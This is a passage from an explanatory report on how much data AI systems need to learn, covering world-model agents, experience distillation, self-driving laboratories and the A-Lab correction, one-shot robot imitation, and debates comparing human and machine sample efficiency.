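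The score also leaves out computation, since reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Judging by ARC Prize's figures, human testers spent about ten minutes on each game, which would cost $5 at a wage of $30 an hour. Astra needed less experience than a typical person but cost far more. That exchange is worthwhile if attempts are expensive enough. For an experiment that takes a week of laboratory time, spending $340 on reasoning to avoid one failed attempt would be cheap.

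ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are much simpler than real settings. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one clear observation can be enough to learn what a key does. An accountant may approve a dinner one day and refuse a similar one the next, so an agent has to see many decisions before it can infer a rule. Failure in the games also does little harm. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a player can restart the current level at any time, and the restart counts as one action. Accounting software can't undo a payment that has already left the bank by restarting.

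### Practice inside a learned simulation

GPT-6 Astra starts with everything it learned in training and learns a game from the information in its input. Other agents start with random weights and use their own play to train a neural network as a world model, which simulates the game. They can then practise in the simulation, which takes computation but no further attempts at the real game.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) is a well-known example. One of its tests, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. The game repeats each action for four frames, so at 60 frames a second this amounts to a little under two hours of play. The system learns in a loop:

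1. A network turns the current screen into a list of numbers that represents the state of the game.
2. A second network predicts, from that state and a possible action, the next state and the immediate reward.
3. Further networks suggest promising actions and estimate a state's value, meaning the total reward that will follow from it.
4. Before each real action, the system tries out several sequences of actions in its simulation and compares them.
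5. The networks then train on the recorded play and on the results of these searches.

The system scores an imagined sequence of k actions as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k v

where r₁ to r_k are the predicted rewards, v is the estimated value of the last state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The search usually finds better actions than the network first suggested. By training on those better actions, the network improves without playing any more. The system also searches again from old situations, because value estimates from early in training come from a much weaker player.

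Researchers scale the scores so that random play is 0 per cent and a human reference player is 100 per cent. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of about 243 per cent and a median of about 129 per cent. The mean is much higher because a few games allow very high scores. In other games, including Alien, Seaquest and Private Eye, the human scored far higher than the agent. Private Eye gives rewards only after long sequences of correct moves. If an agent never reaches a reward in its 100,000 actions, its world model can't learn to predict one from the record of those actions, so more practice in the simulation doesn't help.

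A hundred thousand actions is few for an agent that starts with random weights, but it is far more than a person needs in ARC-AGI-3, where even a long level may take about 50. The comparison suggests how much of the fast learning in ARC-AGI-3 depends on knowledge from earlier training, though it doesn't measure the value of pretraining exactly because the games differ.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) learns without playing the real game. Its world model was trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools. The researchers first trained the model to predict video, then to imitate the human players and predict when they achieved a goal. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model's simulation of the game.

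In the real game, the agent could find diamonds, which may take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No earlier agent had done this after learning only from recordings. This agent succeeded in just 0.7 per cent of attempts, although it reached easier goals along the way much more often. It needed no practice attempts in the game because it had learned from those 2,500 hours of play, which contractors had recorded for an earlier project. The recordings are a large dataset, even if nobody selected them to show the best way to find a diamond.

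The world model was given the player's key presses for only 100 hours of play, a small part of the recordings. It still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had key presses for all the recordings. It learned the rest from video alone. For the firm, this would be like recording its accountants' screens for a year and asking them to explain their clicks for only two weeks. This would save money because video is usually much cheaper to collect than labelled actions.

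Reinforcement learning in a simulation also strengthens actions that succeed only because the simulation is wrong. Suppose a world model of the accounting software, trained on 8,000 domestic claims, wrongly predicts that the software will accept a Swiss receipt like any other. The agent can practise on simulated Swiss claims for weeks and appear to master them, and the error will show only when it submits a real one.

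### From the input to the weights

An agent that learns within its input has to keep a record of its experience there. The record takes up space and increases the computation needed for every later answer. Experience Distillation, a method published in July 2026, moves what the agent has learned into its weights.

In the first stage, the agent attempts a task and sees what happens, including error messages and test results. A record of each attempt stays in its input, so later attempts can build on earlier ones. The second stage uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher has the record in its input, while the student receives only the task. Training changes the student's weights until its responses match the teacher's. The student can then use the experience without the record in its input.

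A common way to measure the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(y | x, c) × ln( p(y | x, c) / q(y | x) )

where x is the task, c is the record, p is the teacher's probability for a possible next token y, and q is the student's. The sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the agent has learned from a rejected claim that airline refunds need their own budget code. The teacher now gives that code a probability of 90 per cent and the ordinary travel code 10 per cent, while the student gives them 20 and 80 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Training brings it towards zero, which it reaches when the two copies give the same probabilities.

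Experience Distillation needed 9.6 times fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. A large saving is plausible because the method learns more from each attempt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an attempt that takes thousands of tokens may produce only a single number, the reward, and even an unusual failure gets the same zero as any other. In Experience Distillation, a teacher model with the record of the attempt in its input can read the error message and avoid that mistake the next time. The student then learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry much more information than one reward. The 9.6 figure covers only attempts, so the method saves money only where attempts are expensive enough to justify the extra computation.

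The method also requires a model that already learns well from its input. The small BabyLM models lacked that ability, so their teacher copy would have little to pass on.

Since the student copies the teacher's responses, it also copies any wrong rule the teacher has learned. If every claim the agent has processed was both small and from a registered supplier, the teacher may have learned to use the size of the claim as the rule. While the record is in the input, an accountant can read it and notice that it contains no small claim from an unregistered supplier. After distillation, the student applies the same rule without the record in its input, so the firm has to keep the original record to find the gap later.

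## Laboratories and robots, where each data point is expensive

A player of ARC-AGI-3 can restart a level with one action. A laboratory that heats the wrong mixture of powders loses the materials and several hours of furnace time, and a robot needs a person to show it each new task.

### Choosing the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, a program picks each experiment and robots carry it out. The usual way of picking is Bayesian optimisation, which repeats four steps:

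1. The program fits a model to the results so far. For each experiment it could run next, the model gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
2. It gives each candidate a score that combines the two numbers.
3. The robots run the candidate with the highest score.
4. The program adds the new result to its data and fits the model again.

A common score is the expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the result would beat the best one so far, counting any worse result as zero. For a prediction μ with standard deviation σ, and a best result b, it is

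(μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

Suppose a laboratory wants the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield of some compound. It got 60 per cent at 700 °C and a poor result at 1,000 °C, and it is considering three other temperatures:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
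|---|---|---|---|
| 710 °C | 62% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| 850 °C | 55% | 15 points | 3.8 points |
| 900 °C | 40% | 10 points | 0.1 points |

The program picks 850 °C. The predicted yield there is below the current best, but it is so uncertain that the true yield could be much higher. Suppose the experiment gives 70 per cent. The model assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, so it raises its prediction for 900 °C, say to 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 8. The expected improvement over the new best of 70 is now 0.4 points at 900 °C and practically zero at 710 °C, so the program tries 900 °C next. If 850 °C had given only 45 per cent, the program would have tried 710 °C next instead.

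The standard deviations depend on the model's assumption about how smoothly the yield changes. If the compound also forms in a narrow band around 775 °C, a model that assumes smooth changes may predict no yield there, with a small standard deviation. An agent that searches for a single spending limit can miss a band of exceptions for the same reason.

### How much this saves, and when it stops saving

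*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published figures for the saving in experiments, defined as the number a reference method needs divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100. Nineteen of the figures compare an algorithm with random search, and their median is 5. Four compare an algorithm with a regular grid and range from 2.5 to 56. Most of the others compare two algorithms with each other.

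Random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a result in the top 1 per cent. A method six times as efficient would need about 12 for the same chance.

The saving also depends on the chosen target. One team tested the toughness of small mechanical structures, first across a grid of 600 designs and then using Bayesian optimisation to choose the designs. The saving was 18-fold if the target was the best toughness found on the grid, and 56-fold if it was the best the algorithm found within a time budget. In later work on the same structures, the algorithm needed a tenth as many experiments when it was given the results of an engineering simulation as a prior.

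Prior knowledge also explains the chemists' early lead in a contest that Adesiji and colleagues describe, in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists got 15 per cent higher yields in the first five experiments. The optimiser overtook their average by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

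The advantage over random search eventually shrinks. Adesiji and colleagues also compared the best results after equal numbers of experiments, and the algorithms' lead was largest after 10 to 20 experiments for each variable that the laboratory can adjust, or 40 to 80 experiments with four variables. After that, the algorithms have little left to improve, while random search keeps catching up. A laboratory that can test most of the possibilities therefore gains little from choosing their order carefully.

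Algorithms also offer little advantage when an ordinary candidate is almost as good as the best one. On the mechanical structures data, no algorithm's result was more than about 1.2 times as good as that of random search, while on one catalyst dataset the ratio reached 23. Noisy measurements can also cancel much of the saving. In simulations where good results occurred only in a narrow region, noise greatly increased the number of experiments the algorithm needed.

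The 33 figures provide less evidence than their number suggests. Only about 40 per cent of the 111 self-driving laboratory papers the team examined included a direct benchmark. In 19 of the 33 cases, researchers replayed old experiments from a table, so the algorithm could only choose conditions that somebody had already tried. Seven cases involved two real sets of experiments and had a median saving of 18, but they are too few and too varied to show that real laboratories save more than simulated ones.

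All these calculations also assume that the laboratory measures each result correctly.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In late 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The targets were crystals that computer calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so.

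For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five mixtures of starting powders, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robot arms mixed and heated the powders, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Other models used this pattern to estimate which compounds the sample contained. If the target made up less than half of the sample, an active-learning program proposed another recipe.

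This program reduced the number of experiments needed by keeping track of intermediate steps. Powders usually react two at a time, and the A-Lab recorded 88 such reactions. If a new recipe would lead to intermediate products already on record, the program could infer the remaining steps without heating anything, which ruled out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes for some targets. However, the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* counts 36 successes and attributes 30 of them to models trained on published recipes.

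The corrections followed a dispute over what the A-Lab had made. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 43 reported products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was a new material. Some diffraction patterns matched known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than they matched the target. About two thirds of the products were probably known compounds with disordered atoms.

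In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixture of their chlorides. The A-Lab's predicted targets were all ordered, with each element in its own positions, because the database of predictions left out disordered crystals, which are hard to calculate. An ordered crystal could therefore count as new even when chemists already knew a disordered version with the same composition. The two versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, and if the elements have nearly the same number of electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the two versions at all. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a new material should have to show that known materials explain the measurements less well, in addition to showing a good match with the target.

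Gerbrand Ceder, a senior member of the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with additional data. According to Chemistry World, he argued that the data confirmed the syntheses. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also conceded that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better than the A-Lab had.

In January 2026, *Nature* published the team's *Author Correction*. The team explained that it had meant "novel" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. It removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. It confirmed 36 and found the evidence for 4 inconclusive. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent, down from 71 per cent.

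The claim of new materials therefore no longer stands, but the two groups still disagree about the syntheses. The A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so it can count some products as successes that its critics consider known compounds. That difference in definition doesn't resolve the cases where Leeman and colleagues saw only a mixture of known compounds. In its reanalysis, the A-Lab team found that the patterns of all 36 products fit satisfactorily only if the target is present.

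The A-Lab moves on to the next target once its analysis reports a success, which makes a weak check more harmful. If the analysis wrongly reports a failure, the laboratory tries another recipe and may still find the right answer, but no later experiment tests a false success. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, while the correction took more than two years. It took chemists who knew about disordered crystals and checked for them to recognize that a compound was already known. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't have shown this.

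The problem has occurred in more than one laboratory. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) gives the example of TaCr₂O₆, which Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted as a new compound. When chemists made it, the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered.

### Removing 99 per cent of the training data

The calculations behind such predictions also take a lot of computing time. Researchers use density functional theory to calculate how the electrons in a material are distributed around its atoms, and they can then work out properties such as the material's energy. A neural network can predict the distribution much faster, but it must learn from calculated examples.

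Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials*, tested how many training examples a network needs. They used data on aluminium, water and two alloys, silicon-germanium-tin (SiGeSn) and chromium-iron-cobalt-nickel (CrFeCoNi). Each calculation gives the electron density at hundreds of thousands of grid points for one arrangement of atoms. The network treats each point as one example, so the datasets contained between 39 and 161 million examples.

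The researchers removed points in three ways. The first removed them at random. The second kept only the points hardest to learn, judged by how strongly each would change the network's weights early in training. The third, coverage-centric selection, discarded some of the very hardest points, divided the rest into 100 bands by difficulty and drew equally from each band where possible.

With coverage-centric selection, removing 90 per cent of the points barely changed the accuracy for any of the four materials. Keeping only the hardest points failed badly once the researchers removed more than 40 to 60 per cent. For water, with 90 per cent removed, this method's error was about 28 times that of coverage-centric selection. It left the network without the easy points, which make up most of the material.

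At 99 per cent, the energy errors for ordinary test cases stayed within the accepted limit for three of the materials and slightly exceeded it for CrFeCoNi. The limit, known as chemical accuracy, is 1 kilocalorie per mole. The team also tested cases unlike the training data:

| Test | All points | 10 per cent kept | 1 per cent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium with a missing atom | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |
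| Aluminium at a higher temperature | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |
| SiGeSn in a checkerboard pattern | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |
| SiGeSn in a larger block | Within limit | Within limit | Slightly over |
| CrFeCoNi with one or two missing atoms | Slightly over | Slightly over | Over |
| CrFeCoNi in new proportions | Within limit | Within limit | Over |

For CrFeCoNi with missing atoms, even the network trained on all the data slightly exceeded the limit, so removing data was only part of the problem. The results for new proportions show the risk of removing data more clearly. The network trained on 1 per cent of the points only slightly exceeded the limit on ordinary tests, but unlike the network trained on the full dataset, it could not handle mixtures outside its training data.

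Hossain and colleagues suggest that most of the data may have been redundant because the electrons at any point depend mainly on the atoms nearby. Two arrangements of atoms can differ as a whole and still contain many points with almost the same surroundings, and the network learns the same thing from each. The researchers described a point's surroundings with 236 to 295 numbers, but several estimates suggest that these vary in only about 65 to 100 independent ways, and a more conservative estimate gives 131 to 201. They don't claim that this explanation predicts how much data one can remove.

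Removing 99 per cent of the grid points saved only training time, which fell by a factor of three to six. As the Polish technology site CHIP pointed out in November 2026, the researchers still had to run the computationally demanding simulations first. One calculation gives the density at every grid point, so removing points doesn't reduce the number of calculations. The CrFeCoNi data came from 552 calculations on 69 mixtures, and the remaining points could still come from all of them. Someone who ran only 1 per cent of the calculations would have five or six, and so no data on most of the mixtures. The experiment didn't test whether a network could learn from so few calculations.

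To save calculations, researchers must know which ones are worth running before they have the results. Hossain and colleagues suggest using fast, approximate calculations to select arrangements of atoms for the slow ones. A group at MIT builds varied training sets for disordered alloys by measuring in advance how diverse the local atomic arrangements are. According to Technology Networks' *A Better Way to Model the Behavior of Metal Alloys*, the usual brute-force approach often takes more than 100,000 hours of computation for one material.

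### Robots that learn from one demonstration

Robots usually learn a task by behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, list how many demonstrations earlier systems used, and introduce a method called MT3 that needs only one per task:

| System | Demonstrations | Tasks | Demonstrations per task |
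|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | About 26,000 | 100 | 260 |
| RT-1 | About 130,000 | 744 | 175 |
| MT-ACT | 7,500 | 38 | 197 |
| MT3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

MT3 doesn't train a network on the new task. It stores every demonstration and, when it receives an instruction such as "open the bottle", does the following:

1. It finds the object in the camera image and measures its shape with a depth sensor.
2. It retrieves a demonstration of the same skill on an object of similar shape and position.
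3. It calculates how the new object's position differs from the one in the demonstration, and moves the gripper to the matching starting point.
4. It replays the recorded movement from there.

A person recorded all 1,000 demonstrations in 17 hours, about one a minute. The robot then succeeded in 78 per cent of 2,000 attempts at the demonstrated tasks. On another 100 tasks, with objects it had no demonstration for, it succeeded in 68 per cent of 200 attempts. These unseen tasks used the same broad skills, so the results show that a movement can transfer from one mug to another, but not that the robot can work out a new kind of movement.

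The researchers built a prior into MT3's design by defining a task as approaching an object and then acting on it. MT3 handles the approach with geometry, without any learning. It also relies on existing vision models to find the object, and the count of one demonstration excludes the data used to train those models. Wang and Johns (2025), in *One-Shot Dual-Arm Imitation Learning*, used a similar combination of alignment and replay to teach a two-armed robot six precise tasks from one demonstration each.

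MT3's failures follow from the same design. It matches the overall shape of an object, so it can fail to account for a kettle's spout and grasp the kettle the wrong way round. It can't correct its movement once the replay has begun, so a small alignment error can make a plug miss its socket. Putting a book into a backpack often failed because the book has to lift the flap, and flaps that look alike may differ in stiffness. Another demonstration with a different backpack would help only if the robot could tell the two backpacks apart.

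In smaller experiments, Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with a single network that learned whole movements by behavioural cloning. MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than the network with 50. But MT3 and similar methods had nearly stopped improving by 50 demonstrations, while the network's progress sped up between 10 and 50. The researchers expect the network to overtake them with enough data, although their experiments didn't include enough demonstrations to show it. Each success rate comes from only 24 or 36 attempts, so the details of the comparison are uncertain.

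The network did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks, so variety helped it as much as quantity did. Unlike the network, MT3 can't combine demonstrations. It always copies a single one, even when the right movement lies between two that it has stored. Demonstrating more objects improved MT3's success with unseen objects but reduced its success with familiar ones, because it sometimes chose a demonstration with a different object in a more convenient position.

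For a workshop that needs a robot to learn a new simple task every day, one demonstration may be enough, especially because a person can check the calculated alignment and stop the robot before it moves. A robot that has to react while it works still needs far more data. The researchers didn't test scenes with an obstacle in the robot's path. They expect MT3 would ignore the obstacle and probably hit it, and that the network would need extra demonstrations to learn to avoid it.

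## Comparisons with human learners and the forecasts built on them

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI systems learn far less efficiently than people. He points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended work even though developers have recorded millions of hours of demonstrations for them. Several forecasts about AI and work depend on how large this difference in efficiency is and whether AI research could remove it.

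### Words and driving hours

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. On his figures, the ratio is 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. For Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, it is about 78,000. Patel adds that, according to the published scaling law, even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data needed for the same loss by only about a factor of ten.

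Patel's second comparison is with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. He argues that even if the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Samuel Knoche disputes such comparisons in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, and gives figures that allow a rough check. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to only about 70 times the teenager's waking hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both ratios are loose because neither company is likely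 to train on every mile its cars drive.

People and models also reach different levels of performance. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that even a weak language model from 2024 knows about far more subjects than any person. Some of the trillions of training tokens therefore go toward breadth that no human learner has. The BabyLM competition avoids this problem by training models on only as many words as a child encounters, and its leading models still often choose the ungrammatical sentence of a pair. This result is better evidence of a gap between human and machine learning than a comparison of token counts, though a child can also see, move and ask questions.

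### Buying expertise one skill at a time

A firm with a new task cares more about what a model needs after pretraining. An educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, but Patel writes that a pretrained model needs at least hundreds of experts for each skill. They produce example answers, explain their reasoning and write marking criteria. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The jobs advertised for these experts are very specific, including one for people who turn old documents into polished Word files.

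Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, financiers and programmers for this work. In February it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned up to $100 an hour and together cost it over $1.5 million a day, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent of that came from developers of general-purpose models, and about two thirds went to the contractors. The revenue figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

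At the top rate of $100 an hour, two thirds of $614 million buys about 4 million hours of work in six months, equal to 2,000 years of full-time work by one person. Lower rates would buy more. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced new funding of $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, and argued that demand for specialised knowledge increases as models improve. He has an obvious interest in that claim, but the company's plans are consistent with it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

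These sums are good evidence that expert data is worth buying, but poor evidence of how much of it a model needs for each skill. Four million hours could be 40,000 hours on each of 100 skills or 400 hours on each of 10,000, and some of the experts test models instead of teaching them. Patel cites no measurement for his figure of hundreds of experts. Fine-tuning experiments with 817 mathematics problems or 78 demonstrations suggest that a model needs much less data when it already has most of the skill.

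### Hidden cues in a video game

Knoche's main reply to comparisons like Patel's is that people never start from nothing. In his view, a learner driver is fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. His best evidence is an experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which changed the graphics of a simple game. Players get no instructions, but most people can guess from the original graphics that they have to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers kept the layout and the shortest route the same and recruited 120 new players for each version.

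| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
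| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | Over 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so in the version with plain blocks. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. This dropout rate suggests that the average time understates the difficulty.

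To check whether the altered graphics were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on smaller versions of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of them. It took nearly twice as many actions only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is designed to treat similar patterns the same way.

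Prior knowledge clearly helps people a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that it explains their whole advantage. In a small pilot game, people needed about 3,000 inputs with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Changing the graphics therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Players still knew how gravity and arrow keys usually work, and no experiment could remove everything they knew. The agent couldn't solve the full-sized game, so its result can't be compared with the 20 minutes people took.

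Strong expectations can also make a learner miss things. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Newer systems allow the opposite test, because a pretrained model also brings a great deal of knowledge to a new task. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all levels, which supports Knoche, at least for games with fixed rules. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel accepts that models learn efficiently from their input and attributes this to how much they can store about each token. Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its input. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens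 and has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, which leaves 0.075 bits per training token. The model can therefore store about 35 million times as much about a token in its input as about one in its training data, though only until the session ends.

### Senses and genes

Children also see, hear and touch things as they learn words. To compare this experience with text, Knoche estimates how much information the eyes send to the brain. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second, and the other eye adds perhaps a fifth more. Over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or a fifteenth as much.

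Patel estimates that a person receives only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood. This differs from Knoche's estimate mainly in how far it compresses what the eyes see. Patel counts an hour of video as about a million tokens, so 12 years would come to 56 billion. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's figure is equivalent to 600 trillion, more than 10,000 times as many. Whether a child sees much more or much less than a language model reads therefore depends on how much of the view counts as repetition. Gwern considers the raw figure meaningless because someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives almost the same picture from one second to the next.

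Evidence from blind people avoids the problem of counting how much data humans take in. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as competent as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, though he gives no measurement. Gwern is more cautious and writes that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often have normal reasoning ability. These cases are strong evidence that human intelligence doesn't come from the volume of what people see, but weaker evidence that a learner could do without physical experience, because a deafblind child still handles objects, moves around and deals with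 other people.

Another possible explanation is that evolution did the pretraining. Patel replies that the genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small to store a trained network of several terabytes. His figure allows one byte for each of the genome's 3 billion letters, but each letter is one of only four, so two bits are enough and the total is 750 megabytes. A trillion one-byte weights take up more than 1,000 times as much space.

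The genome can't contain a trained network, but it can contain useful starting assumptions, because these may be short. The simple rules behind the cellular automaton grids, for example, gave a model a useful start on learning language. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good training settings and goals. Knoche gives curiosity as an example of an inborn goal that researchers can copy. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning system with added rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari benchmark, including some in which earlier agents had rarely reached a reward.

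### What known methods leave unexplained

Knoche attributes more of the gap to size and to methods that large developers haven't fully used. He compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A self-driving car has room for far fewer weights. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion 4-bit weights, or about one for every 4,700 synapses. The underused methods include repeating data, generating synthetic text and practising inside a learned world model.

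Published experiments give a rough idea of how much data some of these could save. The corrected scaling law allows a 7.1-fold reduction with unlimited model size, an ensemble trained for 960 passes needed 12.9 times less data than a weak baseline, and the cellular automata gave a reduction of about 1.5 times. Together, these multiply to 137, which would reduce Kimi K2's ratio of 78,000 to about 570. The real combined saving would probably be smaller, since an ensemble already captures part of the benefit of model size. Prior experience, a difference in what the two learners end up knowing, or a better learning method would have to explain the rest.

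Gwern suspects that model size could matter more than the scaling law implies, because nobody has trained enormous models on small, varied datasets in the right way. The proposal, which Gwern calls speculative, is to train models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps while repeatedly raising the learning rate to unusually high levels. In the scaling-law data, the few very large models that learned from very little text did worse than the law predicted, but those runs didn't use the proposed method.

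Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with everything Waymo has recorded, but he argues that AI would still fall short in a fair comparison. No known general method can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. He says that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

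Knoche replies that the necessary model might be too large for a car's computer. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. He also concedes that some ideas are still missing, particularly on how to train a world model that works in new places. Nobody has run this experiment, so his estimate does little to weaken Byrnes's point.

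Byrnes also objects to counting only real attempts when a system practises in simulation. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that played tens of millions of games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest in a learned simulation, he would still count all the games when comparing it with a person. A firm that pays for each real attempt, however, can reasonably ignore the simulated ones.

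### From a better learner to most jobs

Forethought accepts that current AI needs far more data than people do, and bases its forecast on replacing the learning method. In this forecast, AI systems first become as good as human researchers at AI research. They then improve AI software inside a data centre faster and faster, until they produce a method that can learn a job from no more examples than a person needs, even if the examples are as messy as those people learn from. Companies collect data on each job only after this method exists.

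Developers would build such a method on simulated and digital tasks, and it might fail on real ones. Forethought responds by distinguishing a trained network from its training algorithm. A network that has learned chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for sound, images and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory. Developers could also design a method on code and mathematics and test it along the way on specialised accounting software.

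Most of these examples show that one method can work in many fields, but Forethought's forecast requires one that works with little data in all of them. AlphaZero needed a huge number of games, and EfficientZero V2 learned quickly in only some Atari games. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this unevenness, since every prior favours some tasks over others. Humans are a stronger example because they learn quickly in fields that didn't exist when their brains evolved. But people also created those fields and teach them in ways that suit human learners.

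To supply the data, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which it says would give AI 300 years of experience. The total is right (1,000 × 4/12 is 333 years), but it comes from people working during the same four months. If 1,000 accountants record from February to May, something that each of them meets once in 50 years will appear about seven times. However many accountants take part, though, the recordings won't include any December accounts or show a March decision causing trouble the following January.

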